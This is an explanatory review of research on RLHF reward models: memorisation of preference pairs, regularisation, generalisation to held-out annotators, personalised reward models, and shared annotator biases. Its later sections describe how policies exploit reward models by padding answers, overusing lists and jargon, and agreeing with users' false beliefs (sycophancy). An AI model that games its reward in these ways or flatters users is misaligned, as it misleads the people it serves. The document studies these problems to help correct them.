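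These labels were random draws from the Bradley-Terry formula, so their only error relative to the gold scores was random noise. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to overfitting. Smoothing would probably do little about a quirk that recurs across hundreds of pairs, because the model would learn to predict the quirk, and mixing its predictions into those labels would barely change them.

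### What reward models memorise

Repeated passes also reduce accuracy on human labels. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models for three passes on each of two public datasets. Validation accuracy was highest after the first pass, at 65% and 72%, and fell to 63% and 69% after the third. The researchers still used the models from the third pass because they wanted to study memorisation.

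The lower figures are for PRISM, in which 1,396 people in 38 countries scored replies from 21 language models. Their scores yield 57,900 preference pairs. The other dataset is the English-language part of Community Alignment, or Community for short. About 770 people in India and the United States picked the best of four replies from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at each turn. Their choices yield 137,000 pairs. Neither dataset depends on a few annotators, since the average person supplied about 41 pairs in PRISM and 178 in Community.

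The study's measure, counterfactual memorisation, captures how much the prediction for a pair depends on having trained on it:

```
memorisation = probability of the annotator's choice, pair in training set
             - probability of the annotator's choice, pair held out
```

Memorisation is 0.55 if these probabilities are 95% and 40%, and 0.02 if they are 95% and 93%. It is also 0.02 if they are 30% and 28%, even though the model gets the pair wrong both times, so the researchers also analysed the two probabilities separately.

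To estimate memorisation, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models per dataset, each on a different subset of users. Each user's pairs were included in 20 of the subsets and left out of the other five. Splitting by user keeps people's habits from leaking into the held-out test. But the measure then covers more than memorisation of a single pair, because the 20 models trained on that pair were also trained on everything else its user had labelled. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a minor problem, since memorisation varied much more among one user's pairs than between users.

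Most pairs needed little memorising, because the models predicted them well with or without training on them. To find out what set the others apart, the researchers described each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' own information about users and answers. They then trained a small neural network to predict the measurements from these descriptions and calculated how much each group of features contributed. Larger numbers in the table mean a larger average contribution:

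| Feature group | PRISM, pair in training | PRISM, pair held out | PRISM, memorisation | Community, pair in training | Community, pair held out | Community, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | none (one model) | none (one model) | none (one model) |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
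| Compliance, refusals and related behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| User traits | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

#### Easy pairs

Stronger preferences in PRISM made the reward models more confident mainly on pairs in the training set. On held-out pairs, the strength of the preference made little difference except at the extremes, although one would expect a reward model to get strong preferences right without having seen them. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise easy pairs. A model can safely lower its loss by widening the score gap on a pair it already ranks correctly, but the extra confidence doesn't carry over to new pairs.

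The training loss for PRISM included a term based on how far apart the user had scored the two answers, which may partly explain the PRISM result. Community provides a check because it has no such scores to put into the loss, and preference strength contributed even more to memorisation there. But the researchers had to estimate preference strength in Community from prompts that several users had answered, and users started from a ready-made prompt only about 2% of the time.

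Verhoeven and colleagues say that an ideal reward model would do the opposite and memorise difficult, controversial comparisons while generalising to obvious ones. That is debatable when each pair has only one label. The label on a controversial pair depends heavily on who judged it, so a model that memorises it may be learning one person's taste.

#### Dataset artefacts

In PRISM, memorisation depended most on which of the 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names but could learn their styles. When a user rejected an answer from a generally popular model, the reward models' predictions were much worse on held-out pairs, but only moderately worse on pairs they had trained on. In effect, they had learned a ranking of the 21 models and memorised the exceptions.

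That ranking agrees closely with users' average scores (a rank correlation above 0.8), and a model that people like probably writes better answers. But the ranking can't help in reinforcement learning, where the reward model compares answers that all come from the same policy. Indeed, the reward models did worse on PRISM pairs in which the same model had written both answers.

The evidence on annotators is less clear. User traits contributed little in PRISM, though they should matter a great deal if reward models readily learn the tastes of particular kinds of people. In Community, user traits ranked second for memorisation, mostly because the models predicted the choices of users with at most a secondary education much worse when those users were held out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in English proficiency or topics of conversation. But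 nearly all of the group joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had added to reach less educated people, and that wave contained hardly anyone else. The data therefore can't separate the effect of education from that of the recruitment wave.

Either way, the reward models responded to a group trait that they could infer only from annotators' prompts and choices. This isn't evidence that they learn one person's quirks, because both datasets had so many users that no single annotator's habits would have influenced the models much.

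#### Simple heuristics

Length, complexity, compliance and refusals influenced the models' predictions about twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs. On held-out pairs, the models tended to favour the longer answer, or the one that did what the user asked. They relied on these rules less on training pairs because they had memorised many of the exceptions. Memorising that one user preferred a short answer for one prompt doesn't teach a model when short answers are better.

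The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that finds recurring features in hidden states without a prepared list. In PRISM, it linked the most strongly memorised pairs to short chosen answers, some a single word. Pairs that the models predicted well in either case tended to have long, neutral answers that fully complied with the request. Answers on controversial political topics fell in between, as expected if users with different views prefer different answers. In Community, the same method found no clear pattern, probably because one model wrote all the answers, so they differed less.

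#### How far the results reach

For the main results, the researchers used a reward model with about 1 billion parameters and trained only 22.5 million added weights, which generally leads to less memorisation than training the whole model. In a smaller repeat on PRISM, a 3-billion-parameter model memorised slightly more, and its measurements correlated strongly with those from the 1-billion-parameter model. Models above 10 billion parameters remain untested. Training for three passes probably caused more memorisation than the usual single pass would.

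Each pair's held-out figure comes from only five models, so the estimates are noisy. Together, the feature groups explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community. The findings are also associations, so to show that length itself causes the effect, researchers would have to change the length of answers, or the model's internal representation of length, while keeping everything else the same.

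### What regularisation can fix

A direct reply to overfitting is regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that makes some of the possible scoring rules more costly than others. The method of Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, aims to preserve what the base model learned in pretraining. A reward model's new last layer starts with random weights, and fine-tuning through it can distort useful hidden states. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the original text-predicting layer alongside the new one and train both on the same hidden states:

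```
loss = (1 - α) × Bradley-Terry loss + α × text-generation loss
```

In the most reliable version, the text-generation loss falls when the model gives the chosen answers a higher probability. The hidden states must stay good enough for writing text to keep this loss low, so training is less able to reshape them around a few features that happen to fit the labels.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2B, a small open model, and tested their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on two test sets from other sources:

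| Training | Comparisons | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Regularised | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Regularised | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

On both outside test sets, regularisation with 40,000 comparisons beat ordinary training with 400,000. The gains were larger with less data, as expected if the extra term rules out scoring rules that the labels alone can't. Keeping the hidden states fixed did worse than ordinary training in nearly every test, so a reward model needs to change them somewhat. Averaging three reward models also helped, but usually less than regularisation. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, and losses that require a minimum gap between scores didn't consistently help.

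With the larger Mistral 7B, cutting the data from 400,000 to 40,000 comparisons lowered the average score on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, from 76.3 to 68.2 under ordinary training, but only from 79.5 to 78.3 with regularisation. Much of the difference at 40,000 comes from the reasoning questions, where ordinary training scored 57.9 and regularisation 82.5. Label smoothing alone scored 79.7 on those questions, so the ordinary score may be unusually low, which would exaggerate the benefit of regularisation.

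Yang and colleagues also randomly flipped 25% of the labels in a training set of 20,000 comparisons. Most of the other methods then showed worse overoptimisation, but with the regularised reward model, the gold reward rose and did not decline markedly. Random flips imitate careless mistakes rather than quirks, which would shift many labels in the same direction.

Hong and colleagues' remedy is simpler and targets extreme scores. It adds a penalty whenever the average score in a training batch moves away from zero:

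```
loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × (average score in the batch)²
```

Scores of 10 and −10 add nothing to the average, while scores of 20 and 0 raise it, although both pairs have a gap of 20. The penalty therefore discourages extreme scores that aren't balanced by opposite ones, without directly limiting the gap. In practice, it reduced the spread in the size of the hidden states, which also stayed in a similar range on new prompts and on answers from new models. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, Hong and colleagues report an improvement of more than 5% over ordinary training on the complex tasks in RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. A policy trained against the regularised model wrote answers 40% shorter and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, by 7%. This suggests that padding answers did less to increase the reward.

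Verhoeven and colleagues also trained reward models with a penalty that centres the scores, and the models still memorised dataset artefacts. Neither Yang's nor Hong's experiments tested whether regularisation removes individual annotators' quirks. It probably wouldn't remove a consistent one. For example, a regularised reward model could still learn an annotator's steady preference for answers that mention a doctor, because it can do so without giving extreme scores or losing the language model's ability to write text.

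## Whether reward models carry over to new annotators

If a developer splits the comparisons at random, the same annotators label both the training and test pairs, so learning their habits raises a reward model's test accuracy. To detect this, the developer can hold out all the labels from some annotators, then measure how much lower the model's accuracy is on those annotators' comparisons than on new comparisons from the training annotators.

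The size of the drop depends on how many people supplied the training labels. Imagine pairs of equally good answers in which only one answer mentions a doctor. Half of all people pick that answer 80% of the time, and the other half pick it 20% of the time. A reward model with no information about who is judging can do no better than side with the majority of its training annotators, which gives these average results:

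| Training annotators | Accuracy, same annotators | Accuracy, new annotators | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| 5 | 61% | 50% | 11 points |
| 40 | 54% | 50% | 4 points |
| 500 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |

Researchers who split the comparisons at random would see only the first accuracy column. The annotators' habits are equally strong in every row, but with 500 people they almost cancel out. A small drop therefore means the reward model has learned little about any one person's habits, but the annotators may still differ a great deal. To find out whether they do, researchers have to fit a model to each person and check whether it predicts that person better than the pooled model. In this example, these individual models would reach 80% in every row.

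### Examples that annotators wrote

Earlier research on language understanding also used the annotator split. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets in which paid workers had written the test questions or sentences. In two of them, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a few workers had written most of the examples. The researchers ran three experiments in which they fine-tuned BERT, a language model of that time.

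They first added the worker's ID to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a much larger dataset, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. They then trained BERT to recognise the five most productive workers from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for these workers ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The model could therefore often infer who had written an example without seeing an ID.

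In the last experiment, Geva and colleagues kept five sets of five less productive workers from each dataset out of training, tested on those workers' examples, and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell in all five sets, by 12 to 23 points, though the size of any one drop is uncertain because each test set had only roughly 45 to 130 examples. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in about half the sets and rose in the rest.

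BERT may score lower on a held-out worker's examples only because that worker writes harder questions. To check this, the researchers held out each of the most productive workers in turn, then moved 10–30% of that worker's examples into training while keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just harder, this should barely help. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so BERT had been missing something specific to the worker on those datasets, but accuracy hardly changed on MNLI.

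These results don't transfer directly to preference comparisons. A worker who writes a question leaves traces of her vocabulary and style in the text, so if she tends to make the correct answer the longest, a model can identify her from the text and pick the longest answer. An annotator who compares two answers usually wrote neither of them and only chooses between them. A reward model can learn her habit as part of the average across annotators, but it can apply the habit to her alone only if it can identify her from the prompts. That is possible when annotators write their own prompts, but customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward models.

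### The InstructGPT test

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it, because the model may exploit peculiarities of the labelling process. Ouyang and colleagues later tested for this by dividing their annotators into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group once. Accuracy was 72.4% (± 0.4) on the training annotators and 69.6% (± 0.9) on the held-out ones.

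The drop of 2.8 points is an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing. Ouyang and colleagues call it small and take it as evidence that the reward models generalise to new people. But about 32 annotators supplied the labels in each round, and in the doctor example, 32 people with very strong habits would produce a drop of only about 4 points. A drop of 2.8 points is therefore compatible with large differences between annotators. If the 72.4% includes comparisons the models trained on, part of the drop is ordinary overfitting to those pairs, and the 2.8 points overstate the effect of quirks.

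OpenAI had also selected the held-out annotators, like the rest of the team, partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. The whole team then worked from the same instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Screening removes people whose taste is far from the researchers', and training brings the rest closer together. The experiment therefore estimates how well the reward model would predict the preferences of the next person to pass the same screening, which may be better than it would predict an ordinary user's.

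Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators from the same vendors without the screening test. These annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the main team, and also strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This is some evidence against the idea that the result depends on screening. But the main team preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and a gap in quality that large could easily outweigh any quirks the policy had picked up.

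### Recruiting a wider pool

Two public datasets draw on much more varied people and include a record of who gave each label. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, recruited through the site Prolific. It includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The rest were recruited separately in 33 other countries, but the pool still leans White and Western. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

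*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, and the researchers trained them and checked quality with attention tests and audits. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. A separate survey by the polling company YouGov had 15,000 respondents, who are sometimes mistakenly counted as annotators of the dataset. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM if each turn of a conversation counts once.

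Differences between annotators show up in preference data only if the answers they compare also differ. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by having a language model relabel PRISM's pairs according to one of four sets of values, such as traditional or secular ones, and then training policies on the new labels. Policies trained on PRISM's original answers expressed the chosen values hardly more than before, with win rates near 50%. When the researchers replaced the answers with sets written to represent diverse values, win rates rose to about 70–90%. Every label in the first experiment reflected a definite preference, but the two answers rarely differed in the values at issue. Real differences between PRISM's participants could go undetected for the same reason. Community Alignment avoids much of this problem because the researchers prompted the model for answers that reflect diverse values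 from the start.

### Holding out people from a large pool

The closest counterpart to the InstructGPT test in a large pool is in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split the 941 Community Alignment users with at least 100 preference pairs in English into two halves. A reward model fitted to one half predicted held-out pairs from the other half with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for a model fitted to that other half. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.92.

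With about 470 people in each half, even strong individual habits would mostly cancel out. The researchers also kept the hidden states of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model fixed and fitted only a simple scoring rule on top, which leaves less room to learn quirks than training the whole model.

Changing the prompts and answers along with the people had a far larger effect. A scoring rule fitted to PRISM reached 59.8% on Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for one fitted to Community Alignment and 63.6% for the original reward model. The comparison can't separate the effects of the three changes, but new people alone had barely reduced performance when they came from the same pool and the data came from the same source.

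However, random halves of annotators contain much the same mix of backgrounds. If few members of a small group supplied labels, a reward model might predict that group's choices badly. Both halves would contain a few of these members, so both models would do about equally badly on the group and the drop would stay near zero. A small average drop can hide poor predictions for a minority. To detect these, developers would have to hold out a whole country or education level, or at least report accuracy for each group.

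### Fitting a model to each person

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether individuals differ in ways that a pooled model misses. Their method gives each user a scoring rule with two parts:

```
weights for user u = weights shared by everyone + user u's own deviation
```

The deviation can be positive or negative, so one person's model can reward a feature that another's penalises. Setting every deviation to zero turns the personal models back into one pooled model, and the change in accuracy measures how much the personal part contributed. Among 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The result was the same for the 37 users with at least 250 pairs.

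The researchers then fitted the shared weights to 140 of these users and learned only a deviation for each of the other 60:

| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | With the user's own deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

This resembles Geva and colleagues' test, which moved some of a worker's examples into training, but here the extra data didn't help. With five or ten pairs, the deviation mostly fitted noise.

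A result of zero can also mean that the method is too weak, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences of known strength in PRISM's data, giving two groups of users opposite tastes. With 15 pairs per user, test accuracy rose from 54% without the planted tastes to 83% with them. The method can therefore detect strong, opposed preferences with about as much data per person as PRISM offers. However, the planted signal was large, at half the typical difference between two answers' hidden states. In a separate test with 60 invented users, the method matched only about half of them to their own tastes. The researchers acknowledge that it could have missed weaker preferences.

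*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find recurring differences between answers, then estimated how much the weight on each difference varied between Community Alignment annotators. Annotators differed most over paragraphs versus bulleted lists, where the standard deviation of their weights was 0.42, compared with at most 0.22 for any other difference. The pool strongly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

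Movva and colleagues then fitted a general model to the half of annotators with the fewest labels. For each of the other annotators, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations. Predictions on the person's other conversations improved steadily, by up to 1.1% on AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks outcomes. They achieved gains with fewer conversations by choosing those whose answers differed most in format.

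Learning one weight takes far less data than learning a whole scoring rule, which probably explains why this method produced a gain where Eldagla's didn't. The gain is small because differences in taste matter only on some pairs and for some people. If format decided 10% of pairs and 18% of annotators had the minority taste, a pooled model would get 1.8% of pairs wrong because of formatting, so knowing every annotator's taste in formatting perfectly could add at most 1.8 percentage points of accuracy.

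### How many comparisons a personal model needs

Sixteen conversations in Community Alignment contain 32 to 64 choices, since each has two to four turns. That was enough for a useful estimate of one common feature, but rarer features need far more labels. Under the earlier variance formula, a person has to judge 16 pairs that differ in a feature before the noise in the estimate is as small as a typical personal deviation. If one pair in ten differs in that feature, the person has to make 160 comparisons, about eight times as many as the median PRISM participant supplied.

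Training a separate model for each person works poorly when each person provides little data. One baseline in *EXACT* (2026) trains a small add-on to a reward model for each PRISM user on about 20 pairs, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 59% across three base models. Other methods learn from many people first and then adapt to a new one. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests this on summaries, with 100 or 150 training pairs from each familiar user and 50 from each new one.

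The choice of test pairs matters too. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) separates users properly, training on 280 PRISM users and testing on 378 others. But it keeps only prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalisation, and only pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. Personal taste should matter more on such pairs than on ordinary ones, so gains there can't be assumed to hold in everyday use.

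People's ratings of the finished policies show a similar pattern. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned after two years and talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was trained on the pooled PRISM preferences, and another was trained on the same data but also learned a short code for each user. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the untuned model and the personalized model 5.8 points above the untuned model. Training on pooled preferences therefore produced about three quarters of the personalized model's gain. After full conversations, participants did not reliably rank either of these two models first more often than the other.

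Changed tastes probably don't explain the small difference, since 92% of participants said the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied. Noise is a more likely explanation. Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with their ranking from the same session and found the same favourite in both only 69% of the time. Some of what looks like individual taste in a few dozen labels is probably this kind of inconsistency.

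### Are quirks a minor problem?

Quirks may account for little of a reward model's error. Reward models scored 2.8 points lower on held-out people with a team of about 40 and 0.2 points lower with a pool of hundreds, and personal models added about a point at best. But quirks may also matter more than these results suggest, because the studies used data in which they are hard to detect. OpenAI screened and trained its annotators to judge alike, PRISM's answers were often too similar to separate people with different values, and most participants gave too few labels to learn their tastes.

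Evidence from Community Alignment favours the first view for large pools of annotators. Its annotators came from several countries, its answers were deliberately diverse, and some people labelled hundreds of pairs, yet knowing who was judging barely improved predictions. For a reward model trained on hundreds of people, individual quirks probably lower average accuracy by no more than a point or two.

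That conclusion doesn't extend to small teams. None of these experiments trained a reward model on the labels of only five people and tested it on hundreds of others, where quirks should do the most harm. People's tastes differ, as the split over bulleted lists shows, and a team of five has a good chance of over-representing a minority taste. If 18% of people prefer paragraphs, a random team of five will include at least two of them about 22% of the time, and they will be a majority about 4% of the time. The same applies to each of the many other features on which people differ. Average accuracy may also understate the damage, since a quirk that affects only 2% of test pairs can affect far more of a policy's answers once the policy learns to exploit it.

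Splitting the data by annotator also can't reveal an error that runs through everyone's data. Eldagla and colleagues found such an error while comparing their method with LoRe, an earlier method for personal reward models. LoRe's published code stored chosen answers as plain text but rejected answers as Python lists, with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify the rejected answer by its brackets, and it reached about 98% accuracy on held-out data. With the bug fixed, accuracy was about 59%. The held-out annotators' answers had the same brackets, so splitting by annotator would not have exposed the bug. A preference that every annotator shares, such as one for longer answers, would likewise cause no drop in accuracy on new annotators.

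## Biases that a whole annotator pool shares

Collecting more labels from the same pool does not remove a bias that all its annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers. A reward model that learns the bias scores better even on held-out annotators from that pool, because they share it too.

### What unlimited labels would teach

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what a reward model would learn about sycophancy from infinitely many labels. They define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. For a given prompt, they compare answers that agree with the user to answers that correct the mistake. If a share p of the annotator population would choose the agreeing answer in a pair, the log-odds for that pair are ln(p/(1 − p)). They prove that when the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices exactly, the reward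 model scores agreeing answers higher on average if and only if the average of these log-odds, which doesn't depend on the number of labels, is positive.

A reward model can favour correction even when most annotators choose the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 60% of annotators choose it in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair agreeing would be dangerous and only 1% do. The log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The average over all ten is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

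*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes another shared bias. Annotators tend to prefer text that is highly probable under base models, even when both answers are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward can preserve this preference for conventional text.

### How a mild lean becomes a strong habit

Training the policy enlarges the lean, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward reweights each answer by e^(r/β). Suppose annotators choose an answer with a bulleted list over an equally good answer without one 55% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.2. If 8% of the starting policy's answers contain lists and the answers are otherwise alike, the ideal trained policy behaves as follows:

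| KL penalty β | Odds of a list multiply by | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.8 | 13% |
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 39% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 83% |

The reward model in this example predicts the 55% correctly, but the policy still ends up writing lists most of the time, even though its readers barely care about them.

Real policies drift in similar ways. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), annotators' preferred summaries were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but reinforcement learning doubled the length of the policy's summaries. In dialogue, the share of answers with lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Annotators' preferences can't easily explain the increase in lists, so the reward models probably extrapolated badly to answers unlike those they had seen. Averaging five reward models, each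 pretrained from a different random seed, didn't remove these biases, because averaging cancels only the errors on which the models differ, and all five favoured length and lists.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy. They added a wrong hint to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N selection produced more sycophancy as N grew, and on the others it produced less. This confirms that optimisation shifts answers in the direction of the reward gap, but not that annotators created the gap, because a reward model may also favour a wrong answer when it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

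### Changing one feature at a time

A reward model can exaggerate its annotators' leanings before any policy trains against it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this for five features common in language-model text: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The paper defines vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. It counts any excessive agreement or flattery as sycophancy, whether or not the user is wrong.

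For each feature, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that accidental effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research. Four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets, scored the same pairs.

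People chose the longer version 34% of the time, and the reward models 60%. People chose the version with more jargon 21% of the time, and the reward models about 48%. The reward models also chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. Both groups chose the version structured as a list in nearly nine pairs out of ten. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did, but three commercial language models acting as judges chose them 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human labels with a language model's may therefore introduce a stronger shared bias than the one they remove.

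The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, partly because the human votes were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, while three coin tosses would average 75%. (The comparison is rough because judges could also declare a tie.) Any model would often disagree with votes that close to random. The overall rates, such as 34% against 60% for length, are firmer evidence because they average over all the pairs.

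The researchers then looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 Skywork training pairs. When only one answer had list structure, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices on the controlled pairs and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

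Jargon is the clearest case of a shortcut. The training labels slightly favoured it, but when two answers differed only in jargon, people rejected the one with more of it about four times out of five. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is the only difference. It is also likely that technical words often accompany expertise in ordinary data, so annotators pick the expert answer despite its jargon and the reward model learns to score jargon highly.

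### Training on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation tries to break such links by adding training pairs in which the feature belongs to the worse answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to include it. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, with another 250 ordinary examples for structure and jargon. The changes, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

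| Feature | Model's preference for the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Nearly all of the drop in disagreement came from vagueness and jargon, the only two features for which the interval for disagreement excludes zero. Treating length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs each, also brought the models closer to people on all three, but lowered RewardBench scores by about 0.9%.

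Every new pair puts the feature in the rejected answer, so the model learns to penalise the feature when it should often ignore it. It learns to mark down lists, for example, even though people liked them. This probably explains why disagreement over structure rose, if it did rise. GPT-4o wrote the training and test rewrites from the same instructions, so the gains may be smaller on jargon that people or other models write. The researchers didn't train a policy against the corrected models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the correction survives optimisation.

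### A few hundred pairs are enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran the opposite experiment and put a bias into clean data. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4, and removed the examples that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format, with the formatted answer always preferred. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B for one pass and tested them on 200 similar pairs per format, where an indifferent model would choose the formatted answer 50% of the time:

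| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold text | Chooses lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.14% addition is at most about 100 pairs, and it shifted the preference for lists by 20 points. But the conditions were unusually favorable to the bias. Nothing else in the data contained lists, so no other pair could counteract the new ones, and the two answers in each new pair differed in no other way that could explain the label. A hundred extra pairs would have far less influence in a dataset where a third of the answers contain lists, so the result applies best to rare features.

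The bias then passed to the policies. Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama-3-8B-it on these pairs with DPO. Every policy used more bold text and lists than before, including the one whose reward model had been trained without the added pairs. The format that increased most depended on which format the researchers had added.

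A second experiment started from a less format-heavy model and compared three training methods with the same number of reward-model queries. Ordinary DPO learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, while iterative DPO and PPO repeatedly generate and score new answers from the current policy. Both produced considerably more formatting than ordinary DPO, and iterative DPO reached a similar level after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000. Adding a list is easier than improving the content, and once the policy earns more reward by writing a few more lists, its next answers contain still more lists for the reward model to score highly.

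### When is a liking for length or lists a bias?

Some of these preferences may match what users want. Numbered steps help a reader follow a recipe, and a longer answer often covers more of the question. The crowdworkers in the controlled test chose lists almost every time, and most annotators in the Community Alignment pool also preferred them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) treats length as partly informative about quality, so a correction that removes all of its influence discards some useful information.

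Showing that length is a bias requires comparing answers with equal content. In ordinary data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. But when GPT-4o lengthened an answer without adding anything, people chose it only 34% of the time. People seem to prefer longer answers mainly because of the extra content that usually comes with length. Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

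A reasonable first test is therefore to change only the feature and ask the people the system serves which version they prefer. By that test, the reward models are wrong to favor padding and jargon, but they match people's preferences when they favor lists. But a reader who likes a list at a glance might learn more from a paragraph, and finding that out would require checking what readers understood or did afterwards. The answer also depends on the prompt, since few people want bullet points in a letter of condolence. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects votes on chatbot answers, says the effect of style is hard to separate from genuine preference when users can ask anything.

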